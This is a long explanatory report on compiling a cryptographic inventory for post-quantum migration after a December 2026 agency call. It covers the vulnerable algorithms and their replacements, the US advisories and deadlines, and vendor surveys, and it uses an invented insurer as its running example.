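# Finding Vulnerable Cryptography in Enterprise Systems After the December 2026 Post-Quantum Call

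## The cryptography to be replaced and how businesses lose track of it

Companies use cryptography to keep data secret, check who is at the other end of a connection and detect tampering. Much of it depends on public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, in which each party has two mathematically linked keys, a public one that anybody may see and a private one that stays hidden. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one, though there is no public evidence that such a machine exists yet. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

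On 2 December 2026, US agencies and large technology companies urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) faster, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. In this report, "the December call" means those statements and others from allied agencies and technology companies the same week. The first step they ask for is a cryptographic inventory, a maintained record of what cryptography an organisation uses, where and for what purpose. Most of the people who have to compile this inventory did not choose the cryptography they are looking for.

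The example throughout is an invented insurer that runs 400 applications. Its own developers built 160, and the other 240 are vendor-controlled systems, meaning that only the supplier can fully inspect or change their cryptography. One of the insurer's customers opens a browser to look at a medical claim.

### One login, from browser to database

The browser first reaches a load balancer, the machine that distributes incoming traffic among the insurer's web servers. The two set up a connection with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web and application traffic. They begin with key establishment, in which they agree on a secret key. Each side picks a random private number for this session only, computes a public value from it and sends that value to the other. Each then combines its private number with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who has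 seen only the two public values cannot compute the secret with today's computers.

So far the browser shares a secret with another party but has not verified who that is. The load balancer therefore sends a certificate, a signed file that ties a public key to the insurer's web address. A certificate authority, an organisation whose public key ships with the browser or the operating system, signs the certificate. A digital signature is data that proves who issued a message, certificate or program and that nobody has altered it. Only the holder of the private key can make one, and anyone with the public key can check it. The browser checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then a fresh signature that the load balancer has made over this session's messages. Someone who had copied the certificate but lacked its matching private key could not make that second signature.

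From here on, the traffic uses symmetric encryption, in which one shared key encrypts and decrypts the data. The usual method is AES, which is far faster than public-key methods. Hash functions such as SHA-256, which reduce any input to a short fingerprint, help derive keys and detect changes.

A single log entry can name several kinds of cryptography. *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which the US standards agency NIST last updated on 4 December 2026, gives the example "ECDHE-RSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256". ECDHE is elliptic-curve key establishment, RSA is the signature method, AES128-GCM encrypts the traffic and SHA256 is the hash function. A quantum computer threatens ECDHE and RSA.

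The load balancer decrypts the traffic and opens a second TLS connection to an application server, this time using a certificate from the insurer's internal certificate authority. A login service checks the password and issues a signed token, a small file that identifies the customer. Other applications accept the token after checking its signature. The claim is stored in a database, encrypted with AES. A key management service holds the AES key, which may itself be encrypted with an RSA key. By the time the claim appears on screen, these systems have used public-key cryptography for at least five separate purposes, on machines run by several teams and suppliers.

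### What a quantum computer would break

RSA is safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. Elliptic-curve methods and the older Diffie-Hellman key exchange depend on the difficulty of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Shor's algorithm, which runs on quantum computers, solves both problems efficiently, so longer keys would delay an attack only slightly. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists as vulnerable every public-key method that businesses commonly use, for both key establishment and signatures. That document is NIST's draft; the final version came out in October 2026.

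Symmetric encryption faces a different and much weaker attack, Grover's algorithm, which can search N possible keys in roughly √N steps. Key lengths don't need to double to resist it, as the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda showed in April 2026 in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*. Many people think they do because the algorithm seems to cut the work of guessing a 128-bit AES key from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. But its steps have to run one after another, and dividing the search among machines wastes most of the gain. If 2¹⁶ machines share the search, each has 2¹¹² keys to cover, which takes 2⁵⁶ steps. This cuts the waiting time by a factor of only 2⁸ and raises the total work to 2⁷².

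Valsorda calculated that the attack needs about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel, even if each performs a million operations a second for ten years without a fault. Valsorda also cites a 2026 estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm takes about 70 million operations, which would take minutes. The gap between the two attacks is a factor of more than 10²³.

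NIST agrees, and Regenscheid (2026) confirmed in slides from March that approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security remain approved. Both judgements concern known attacks and predate the December call, and NIST's answer on AES is conditional on nobody finding a new weakness in the cipher. Still, a company that queues every use of AES-128 for replacement is misdirecting its effort. The exception is CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency (NSA) list of approved algorithms for classified, military and intelligence systems, which requires 256-bit symmetric keys. Valsorda reads that requirement as a preference for a uniformly high security level, not a response to quantum computers.

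### The replacements

NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM replaces current methods of key establishment. In TLS, the browser generates a key pair and sends the public key, the server uses it to wrap a fresh secret, and the browser unwraps the secret with its private key. ML-DSA is the general-purpose signature method for certificates, tokens and software. SLH-DSA is a slower signature method that relies only on hash functions. It is a backup in case the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA turns out weaker than expected. NIST chose another method for key establishment, HQC, in March 2025.

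Many systems will run old and new methods together for a while. In such a hybrid, the two sides derive their key from both an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, and the key should stay secret as long as either method remains unbroken. For example, the remote-login program OpenSSH offers "mlkem768x25519-sha256", where x25519 is the elliptic-curve half. Somebody compiling an inventory might see "x25519" in that name and wrongly mark the connection as quantum-vulnerable, meaning that it relies on public-key cryptography that a large enough quantum computer could break.

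Sometimes the change takes more than replacing one algorithm's name with another's. The new keys and signatures are mostly larger, and Banerjee, Reddy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* that some protocols may need significant redesign.

### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

An attacker who taps the insurer's network today can store the encrypted session, including the two public values from key establishment. With a quantum computer, the attacker could later compute one side's private number, rebuild the AES key and read the claim without breaking AES itself. This attack is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Modern TLS uses a new key for every session, which protects old sessions if a thief steals the server's long-term key but does not stop this attack. Because the attacker must break each session separately, early attackers would probably pick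 their targets.

Upgrading encryption later does not protect traffic that somebody has already recorded. Moody and colleagues describe this risk using Mosca's theorem. X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the migration will take, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. If X + Y is greater than Z, some data will be exposed. Suppose the insurer must keep medical claims confidential for 20 years and needs 8 years to migrate. A quantum computer that can break the encryption in less than 28 years would then expose some of those claims. The estimates that NIST collects for when such a computer will exist range from 2030 to more than thirty years away.

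The timing is different for forgery. A signature that proves identity at login has to hold only at the moment of the check, so an attacker in 2036 cannot impersonate a customer in a session that ended in 2026. Moody and colleagues accept that authentication may keep using quantum-vulnerable methods until a quantum computer can break them, at which point organisations must switch those methods off. An attacker with such a machine could immediately forge the insurer's certificates, produce login tokens for any customer or sign malicious software as if it came from a trusted supplier. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from October 2026, lists this threat separately as "Trust Now, Forge Later".

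Some signatures cannot wait until last. For example, some devices check software updates with code that nobody can change after manufacture. If these devices will still be running when a quantum computer can break current signatures, their root of trust (the key or component from which a device checks all its other software) must be quantum-resistant when the company buys them. Signed contracts that must remain enforceable for decades pose a similar problem. A new signature method also works only once the signing system, the checking system and the certificate authority all support it, which takes far longer than changing a setting on a load balancer.

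### How cryptography arrives without a record

The insurer's staff remember choosing hardly any of the cryptography in the customer's login. The load balancer is an appliance, a machine sold with its software installed, and the manufacturer chose its algorithms. The application server leaves TLS to the operating system, whose supplier can change the default algorithms. The insurer's own application code may never mention RSA or elliptic curves. Disk encryption and some network encryption run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), notes that many suppliers fix the kernel's list of algorithms when they build it.

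Software libraries bring in more cryptography. For example, a developer adds a package that reads claim forms. That package relies on another to fetch files over the network, and the second one contains a copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, so the developer has added a TLS implementation without meaning to. Some programmers compile a library's source code directly into their own program, which leaves no separate file with a recognisable name. In the insurer's oldest applications, the cryptography may be mixed in with the business logic. Barker and colleagues describe critical systems of this kind that run on obsolete technology and whose original staff have left.

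Certificates multiply because different teams get them from different sources. At the insurer, the web team buys them from a commercial authority, the Windows team issues its own for internal machines, the cloud team lets its provider issue and renew them automatically, and a group of developers has set up a fourth source for test systems that have since gone live. Each source keeps its own log, so nobody can list all the insurer's certificates, even though each team can fully account for its own.

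Firmware, the software built into a device, is even easier to overlook. Servers, printers and door-badge readers may check signatures as they start up, before any program the insurer installed is running. In many small devices, the manufacturer fixes the algorithms when it compiles the firmware, and nobody can load new ones afterwards.

With hosted services, the insurer can observe the TLS connection to a supplier's payroll system from outside, but not how the supplier encrypts its backups, signs its internal messages or connects to its own subcontractors. Cloud contracts usually make the provider responsible for securing the underlying machinery and the customer for securing its data and settings, and much of the cryptography falls on the provider's side. NIST uses the term "cryptographic debt" for the risk that builds up when an organisation deploys cryptography piecemeal like this and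 never inventories it.

The insurer's asset register might show that the claims portal runs on twelve Linux servers, belongs to the claims department and was last patched in October, but none of that indicates which key-establishment method the portal uses. A software list is more useful because it may show OpenSSL and its version number, but OpenSSL contains dozens of algorithms, old and new. Which one runs depends on the configuration and on the other party, because TLS lets the two sides negotiate. The same server can use ML-KEM with a customer's new browser and elliptic curves alone with a repair shop's old software.

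Even knowing the algorithm is not enough, because the risk depends on how it is used. RSA that protects a stored encryption key is already exposed to harvesting, while RSA that signs a login token is not, and a software list shows the same library for both. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a machine-readable list of the algorithms, keys, certificates, protocols and libraries in a product, supplies some of the missing information. Barker and colleagues advise organisations to find out what their existing asset, configuration, vulnerability and log tools do not show about cryptography, and to add discovery functions where needed.

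### Crypto-agility

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it. Software usually achieves this by keeping the cryptography separate from the application. The application calls a standard interface to encrypt or sign data, a library behind the interface performs the operation, and an administrator's policy determines which algorithms the library may use. Barker and colleagues give the example of a policy that blocks new encryption with Triple DES, an obsolete cipher, but still allows decryption so that staff can open old files. A policy can't control a cipher this way if it is written into the application's own code.

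NIST standardised AES in 2001 as the successor to Triple DES but did not disallow the older cipher until 2024, so replacing one algorithm took 23 years. The post-quantum migration has to replace all the public-key algorithms. Cryptographic agility also has drawbacks. Every additional option makes a system harder to test, and if the negotiation is not properly protected, an attacker can push two systems into choosing the weakest method that both still accept.

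Agility also doesn't help a business keep a record of the cryptography it uses. An application that takes its TLS from the operating system may be among the easiest at the insurer to change. But the insurer might not notice if a routine update moved the application to ML-KEM, or if it stayed on elliptic curves for years because one business partner's server supported nothing newer.

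## Working out what the December 2026 call requires

On 2 December 2026, US agencies and technology companies published several documents for different readers. News coverage often treated them as one document. A company relying on that coverage could adopt a deadline that does not apply to it, or rush to fix a weakness that nobody has publicly described.

### What the agencies and companies published

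The broadest document is a joint statement that the NSA issued with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which is part of the White House, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises civilian agencies and private companies. The three agencies wrote that the newest AI models can solve previously unsolved mathematical problems, and that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. After consulting those companies, they judged that the advances are not an "immediate and widespread threat". They still want industry to upgrade quickly, and the sectors they name as responsible for providing secure services include financial services and healthcare, both of which the invented insurer works in.

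In a separate press release, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems (the US government's systems for classified, military or intelligence work) to speed up their move to PQC immediately. It also called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a significant threat. The two documents can both be right, because a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few valuable targets, or widespread but some years away. The NSA's technical instructions are in a third document, the advisory *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*.

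The companies' part of the call is two sentences long. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle back the government's guidance and say they are working to help others follow it. They ask organisations to move to the algorithms in NIST's standards, but don't mention the NSA's stricter list, CNSA 2.0. Eddy (2026) counts nine companies in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, but the statement lists eight.

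Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded more calmly. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wants organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to move faster, as quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). He suggested two steps they can take now: adopting the NCSC's recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and finding out what their cloud providers plan. He recommended a measured approach for most other users. A day later, British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

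### The advisory's six steps

gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gives the steps in order:

1. Inventory where the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and code signing.
5. Update software and firmware so that they support PQC.
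6. Triage the systems that nobody can upgrade, and monitor for weak cryptography that is still running.

The NSA's press release has its own list of six actions, which is easy to confuse with this one. Some of the NSA's actions concern purchasing, such as writing CNSA 2.0 into contracts and buying equipment with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the first step, in which the NSA tells operators to record the algorithms each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates, and to look especially for algorithms that appear in neither CNSA 2.0 nor its predecessor, CNSA 1.0. The NSA's examples include DSA (an old signature method), EdDSA (a newer one that uses elliptic curves), pairing-based cryptography, outdated Diffie-Hellman settings, and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. That last group includes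 P-256 and X25519, two of the curves that web servers use most.

For the insurer, a log entry such as "ECDHE-RSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256" is therefore not enough. It shows that the connection used an elliptic curve and an RSA key, but not which curve or how long the key was. Someone has to get the curve and key length from the server's configuration, its certificate or a test connection.

The version of TLS matters in the second step because the new methods need room in the opening exchange. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a June memo to federal agencies, Vought (2026) explains that the browser's first message in a hybrid TLS 1.3 connection carries both an elliptic-curve public value and an ML-KEM public key. To enable this, the insurer may only need to change settings on a modern load balancer. But if it also switches off older versions of TLS, it will cut off any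 repair shop whose software cannot use 1.3, so it has to find those shops first.

The other steps do not strictly follow their numbered order. Suppose the insurer creates a new internal certificate authority that signs with ML-DSA (step 3) and issues a new certificate to the server that handles claims (step 4). Any application that does not yet support ML-DSA will reject the certificate and drop the connection. The insurer therefore has to update those applications (step 5) before it can finish step 4. It also has to distribute the new authority's public key to every machine that will check its signatures. A sensible plan would take one group of connected systems at a time through steps 3 to 5, rather than finishing each step across all 400 applications before starting the next.

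#### The RSA-3072 stopgap

Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA suggests larger versions of familiar algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, for systems that cannot move to PQC yet. Longer keys add a real security margin against ordinary computers, but they barely slow a quantum computer, so they would not protect recorded traffic from an attacker who waits for one.

Most organisations would have a lot to change even to reach the stopgap. Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates it sees across its customers use RSA-2048 and that none are post-quantum. Those figures come from only one vendor. A company with that mix would have to replace nearly all its certificates to reach 3,072 bits, then replace them again for ML-DSA. Replacing them twice makes sense where software renews certificates automatically,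 or where a supplier won't support ML-DSA for years. Elsewhere it may be better to wait and move straight to ML-DSA.

RSA-3072 also solves only part of the problem in TLS 1.3, which allows RSA for signatures but no longer for key establishment. Key establishment there needs ML-KEM or, as a temporary measure, a larger curve such as P-384.

### What the AI companies found

The agencies have not said which algorithms the discoveries affect, how the attacks work or what resources they would take to run. In place of these details, some early coverage used research that Anthropic had published two days before the call. Otto, for example, presented the NSA's advisory as following Anthropic's disclosures about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

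In that research, an internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem but much more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, examined the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but it expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue migrating. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

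This research is unlikely to have prompted the December call. The agencies are urging everyone to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and they would do the opposite if they had just learned that those two algorithms were failing. Matishak and Martin noticed on the day of the call that the NSA referred to several companies and left its lattice-based standards unchanged. The NCSC then confirmed that the lattice work and the undisclosed discoveries are separate, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

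On 3 December, NIST (2026) replied in a short statement that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their planned transition aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the reassurance appears to cover only the published lattice work. NIST named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures. The reassurance does, however, cover the algorithms a company would choose as replacements. The lattice results are a reason to make ML-KEM and ML-DSA replaceable in turn, but not to wait for something better.

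#### Reading between the lines

Several cryptography specialists have tried to infer from the NSA's wording what the undisclosed discovery is. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda argues that the discovery is probably an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies, nobody has announced a leap in quantum hardware, and a new quantum algorithm alone would not threaten systems today. The NSA also tells operators to look for the smaller curves while tolerating P-384 and RSA for now, which suggests that the attack affects the smaller curves.

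Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts that much can be inferred from the list about which algorithm is affected. P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more were already the NSA's choices before this advisory, so they would probably appear in it whether or not anyone had found a new attack. Garrett adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, and that leaving one out does not imply that it is insecure. Accepting RSA-3072 but not P-256 is a little odd on its face, because NIST rates them as about equally strong against ordinary computers. But that distinction predates the advisory, so Hurst seems right that the list is weak evidence about which algorithm is affected.

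The first part of Valsorda's argument is stronger, though it doesn't identify an algorithm. People who may know more have also given hints. According to Tsai, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Soghoian reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, with the warning that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. A cryptographer may call an algorithm broken once an attack beats its advertised strength, even if nobody could afford to carry it out. The hints don't quite agree, because Prince's advice also covers RSA, while Schneier's source mentioned only one curve.

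An attack that runs on ordinary computers would change some of the migration timing. NIST's draft guidance allowed a later move to post-quantum signatures because NIST assumed that forging a signature takes a quantum computer. If P-256 is weak against ordinary machines, an attacker might be able to forge certificates or login tokens much sooner. Valsorda therefore treats post-quantum authentication as work for now rather than later, but still puts key establishment first. Data sent over connections that already use a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM should stay secret even if X25519 is broken.

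The insurer can start before deciding who is right. But it should record each curve and key length separately, so that it can find every use of P-256 on the day somebody publishes the details. If it recorded only "elliptic curve", it would have to search everything again.

### What "immediately" can mean

Most of the advisory's steps are slow. In *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, finds a "strange tension" between an urgent headline and a list of work that will take months to years. Operators can change some settings at once, but the rest is a phased programme of infrastructure upgrades. Some of these must happen in sequence; for example, operators must set up the authority that signs new certificates before issuing them. Federal buyers also face a shortage of validated products. Dalton adds that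 any agency that needed this advisory to begin its inventory had already ignored the June executive order and the budget office's memo.

Dalton reads "immediate" as an instruction to start work now by finding the money, getting senior managers' attention, contacting vendors and beginning the inventory. It does not mean deploying new algorithms on equipment that cannot handle them, which Dalton expects would cause outages. The government's timetable supports this reading. Under Vought's memo, civilian agencies have 2026 and 2027 for planning and inventory, and priority systems are not expected to finish changing their key establishment until 2030. The NSA's release of 2 December sets no new completion date.

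Dalton also argues that the disclosure doesn't change what organisations should do, because the steps are the same however urgent they are. The goal is the same, but the order of the steps may change. If an ordinary computer can attack P-256, it becomes worth changing settings this month to move exposed connections to ML-KEM or P-384, even though the rest of the programme will take years.

Other experts tried to calm people down that week. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that readers were making too much of the advisories, which set a strategic priority and do not signal a tactical emergency. The experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. In todb's *Cryptography whiplash* (2026), the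 security company runZero also rejected the idea that all internet encryption is broken.

Keenan Skelly, chief executive of Divergent Labs, went further and told gHale that "nobody broke RSA". An outsider cannot know that while the discoveries remain secret. Skelly has better grounds for saying that the NSA's recommended algorithms have not changed and that only the pace has. Companies should not conclude from the calls for calm that this was a routine notice. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

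Soghoian worries that panic will produce something like the rush to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. For the insurer, a failed certificate change that stops customers from filing claims is a more certain harm than an attack nobody has described. This risk is a good reason to test changes on a few systems first, but it doesn't justify delaying the inventory, which should not interrupt any service if the insurer does it carefully.

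### Whom the deadlines bind

National Security Systems have the earliest dates, which the NSA (2026) set out on 1 October, two months before the call. From 2027, all new commercial products for these systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms, and by 2030 agencies must phase out older systems that cannot. Otto gives the starting date as 1 January and says products must use the algorithms, which is slightly stronger than the NSA's wording.

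CNSA 2.0 is also stricter than NIST's standards because it requires the largest versions of the new algorithms, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. Valsorda notes that the NSA limits CNSA 2.0 to National Security Systems in a footnote and otherwise refers to PQC in general. So a private company can follow the advisory's steps with smaller NIST-approved versions, such as ML-KEM-768.

#### Civilian agencies: 2030 or 2035?

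Civilian agencies follow different rules. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026, and two days later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Vought's memo, M-26-15, to carry it out. The memo excludes National Security Systems. News reports differ on the deadline. Otto writes that the order moved the date for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin write that agencies have until 2035.

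Matishak and Martin are right about the final date. They report that the order requires agencies to change key establishment in their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031. The memo sets the same deadlines and leaves the remaining systems until 2035, depending on risk and on what suppliers can offer. The confusion probably comes from the memo's first instruction, to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by 31 December 2030. This is an objective for the whole migration, but it doesn't require agencies to finish by that date.

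The priority systems are those whose failure would do severe damage, those the government classes as high value assets, and others that hold highly sensitive data or seem especially vulnerable. Each agency also had to submit a migration plan by 22 October 2026, 120 days after the memo. Agencies must support TLS 1.3 or a successor by 2 January 2030.

#### Contractors and private companies

The memo addresses agencies and the systems they own or operate, so it affects suppliers mostly through purchasing. Vought tells agencies to include PQC in their requirements for the product categories that CISA has listed, and to agree with their authorised cloud providers on who will migrate what. If the insurer sold software or claims processing to a civilian agency, it should expect new contract terms, and the contract would set its deadline. Suppliers of National Security Systems face the stricter CNSA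 2.0 requirements.

None of these documents imposes a duty or deadline on a private company with no federal business, though it does get strong advice from its government and from companies that probably supply much of its technology. Some of those suppliers have set themselves earlier targets. Google plans to complete its own switch by 2029, as Otto notes, and its products may change on that schedule rather than on its customers' schedules.

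#### NIST's dates

The transition guidance under discussion in November 2026 was NIST IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, which NIST had finalised in October. Federal agencies must align their plans with it, and private companies can use it as a benchmark. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030. An organisation may still use a deprecated algorithm but has to accept some risk. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker sizes, such as RSA-2048, after 2030 and disallowed the rest after 2035.

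The change shortens the life of the RSA-3072 stopgap. Under the draft, a company that moved to 3,072-bit keys in 2027 could have expected to keep them until 2035 without a warning from NIST. Under the final version, that warning comes after 2030. It may come sooner, since NIST said on 3 December, according to Soghoian, that it would soon release a more aggressive timetable. Any plan the insurer writes this month should treat 2030 as the latest likely date for deprecation and allow for an earlier one.

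| Organisation | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers and suppliers of National Security Systems | New commercial systems must be capable of supporting quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Owners of National Security Systems | Phase out older systems that cannot support those algorithms | By 2030 |
| Civilian federal agencies | Submit a migration plan to OMB and ONCD | 22 October 2026 |
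| Civilian federal agencies | Support TLS 1.3 or a successor | 2 January 2030 |
| Civilian federal agencies | Remove as much quantum risk as feasible | 31 December 2030 |
| Civilian federal agencies | Move priority systems to post-quantum key establishment | By 2030 |
| Civilian federal agencies | Move priority systems to post-quantum signatures | 2031 |
| Civilian federal agencies | Complete the migration of remaining systems | By 2035 |
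| Suppliers to civilian agencies | Meet the PQC requirements in their contracts | Set by each contract |
| Organisations that follow NIST's guidance | Treat RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography as deprecated | After 2030, with an earlier date likely |
| Private companies with no federal business | No duty under these documents, but agencies urge them to start now | None |

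## Setting up the inventory: who owns it and what it records

A company needs to put someone in charge of the search for cryptography before it begins, and many haven't. In Axiad's *The PQC Confidence Gap* (2026), 46% of all respondents and 66% of those in government had no single named person leading their move to PQC. Centiment surveyed 315 security and IT leaders for Axiad between 15 and 28 July 2026, all at US organisations with 500 or more employees. Most of the 46% do have people working on the problem. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 39% of all respondents share the responsibility across a team with no single owner. Axiad has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells software that ranks identity and cryptographic risks and names an owner for each.

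IBM asked a different question, who has primary responsibility for "quantum-safe initiatives", and also got scattered answers. *Secure the post-quantum future*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in October 2025, covers 750 executives in 28 countries, all at organisations with at least $250 million in annual revenue. The chief technology officer (CTO) came first with only 16%, ahead of the chief information security officer (CISO) with 11% and the chief information officer (CIO) and head of research with 10% each. The other answers ranged from the chief data officer to the chief executive. Unclear ownership was a barrier for 42% of respondents. IBM sells both inventory tools and consulting for this work.

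Some coverage gives a much more decisive version of the IBM result. PQShield's *Quantum Safe is the New Cloud Migration*, an interview with Antti Ropponen of IBM Consulting, cites an IBM study for the claim that the CTO's office or heads of technology transformation lead more than half of these programmes. Quantum Zeitgeist's *CTO Offices Now Lead 50%+ of Quantum-Safe Programs* then repeated the claim in its headline. Both also give IBM's 11% for CISOs, so they probably rely on the same survey, but that survey gives CTOs 16% and has no category for heads of transformation. The combined share for the CTO, the CIO and the heads of research, data and innovation is 53%, which may be where "more than half" came from.

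KPMG's *Quantum risk isn't tomorrow's problem, it's today's cybersecurity preparation gap* reports that 41% of organisations are concerned about falling behind in preparing for quantum threats. KPMG, which sells cybersecurity consulting, takes the figure from its own Global Tech Report 2026 but doesn't give the sample or survey dates beside it. The figure doesn't show the state of these organisations' inventories, since a company with an excellent inventory might still be concerned.

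### How far companies have got

Three other companies that sell certificates or key-management products have paid for surveys about progress. Entrust sponsored Ponemon Institute's *The 2026 Global Study on Postquantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026) and described the survey's sample in *Digital Trust on a Deadline* (2026). DigiCert (2026) published its second annual survey in July, and *87% of Organizations Are Pursuing PQC. Only 7% Have Deployed It* (2026) explains what DigiCert counted as deployment. Woollacott (2026) reports Sectigo's results in *Security leaders brace for an overhaul of public key infrastructure*.

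| Survey | Date and respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axiad | July 2026; 315 security and IT leaders in the US | 75% have a continuously updated inventory |
| IBM | Published October 2025; 750 executives in 28 countries | 30% have taken an inventory |
| Ponemon, for Entrust | Published January 2026; more than 4,000 IT and security professionals worldwide | 32% are taking an inventory, ensuring crypto-agility or both, down from 38% a year earlier |
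| Sectigo | Published October 2026; IT and security leaders | 44% have mostly completed an assessment of vulnerable systems |
| DigiCert | Published July 2026; 1,001 decision-makers in the US, UK and Australia | 87% are planning, testing or implementing PQC; 7% use it in more than half their certificates |

Axiad's 75% is the least trustworthy figure. In its press release, Axiad (2026) reports that 90% of CISOs and CIOs claimed an up-to-date inventory, but only 33% of the architects and certificate specialists who handle the cryptography did. Axiad warns that its sample of specialists is small. The two groups also probably work at different companies, so the gap doesn't show staff contradicting their own bosses. Pogorelec suggests that some specialists may not see inventories kept elsewhere in the organisation.

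Axiad's survey also found that 51% of companies had never formally tested whether their public-facing systems support post-quantum key establishment. Since 75% reported having a current inventory, at least 26% must have reported one without ever running that test. Those companies may be calling a list of certificates an inventory.

IBM's 30% is more believable, although respondents rated their progress on a five-point scale, and the figure may include inventories that are only mostly complete. Ponemon's figure fell from 38% to 32%. Some companies may have given up, but others may have finished their inventories and moved on, since the share testing PQC in their own systems rose from 10% to 21%.

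Across the surveys, companies put very different people in charge, responsibility is often unclear, and far more companies are planning than have changed most of their certificates. The surveys don't establish how many companies have an inventory good enough to work from. They all rely on self-reported data and came out before the December call.

### How the work stalls between teams

Suppose the insurer's security team discovers that the load balancer in front of the claims portal supports only elliptic curves for key establishment. The security team can't log in to it, so they ask the network team to enable ML-KEM, but the network team needs new firmware from the manufacturer. The purchasing team is about to renew the support contract for three years, but nobody has told them to ask for PQC. The claims application team is worried about repair shops with old software and wants to change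 nothing until spring. Although every team has behaved reasonably, the connection will probably still use elliptic curves in 2029.

Manufacturers have an extra difficulty because factory engineers, who are responsible for keeping production going, may refuse to let anyone scan or restart a machine outside a planned shutdown. KPMG notes that updates to such equipment can be years apart. If the security team owns the inventory but the factory team controls access to the machines, the factory's part of the inventory may stay blank until a manager with authority over both teams resolves the conflict.

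In a 2023 factsheet, CISA, the NSA and NIST recommended that procurement experts for office and industrial technology lead the inventory and involve suppliers, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA, NIST factsheet addresses migration to post-quantum cryptography*. This has some appeal for the insurer because vendors control 60% of its applications (240 of 400). But purchasing staff would struggle with the 160 in-house applications, where someone has to read code and configuration files.

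Vought's June 2026 memo to federal agencies divides the work better. In its sample allocation, the CIO and CISO are accountable for priorities, accepted risks and resources. A migration lead coordinates the work and reports to senior managers, and a technical lead oversees the inventory. The offices that buy systems put PQC into vendor requirements, the chief financial officer helps with the budget request, and each system's owner makes the changes to it.

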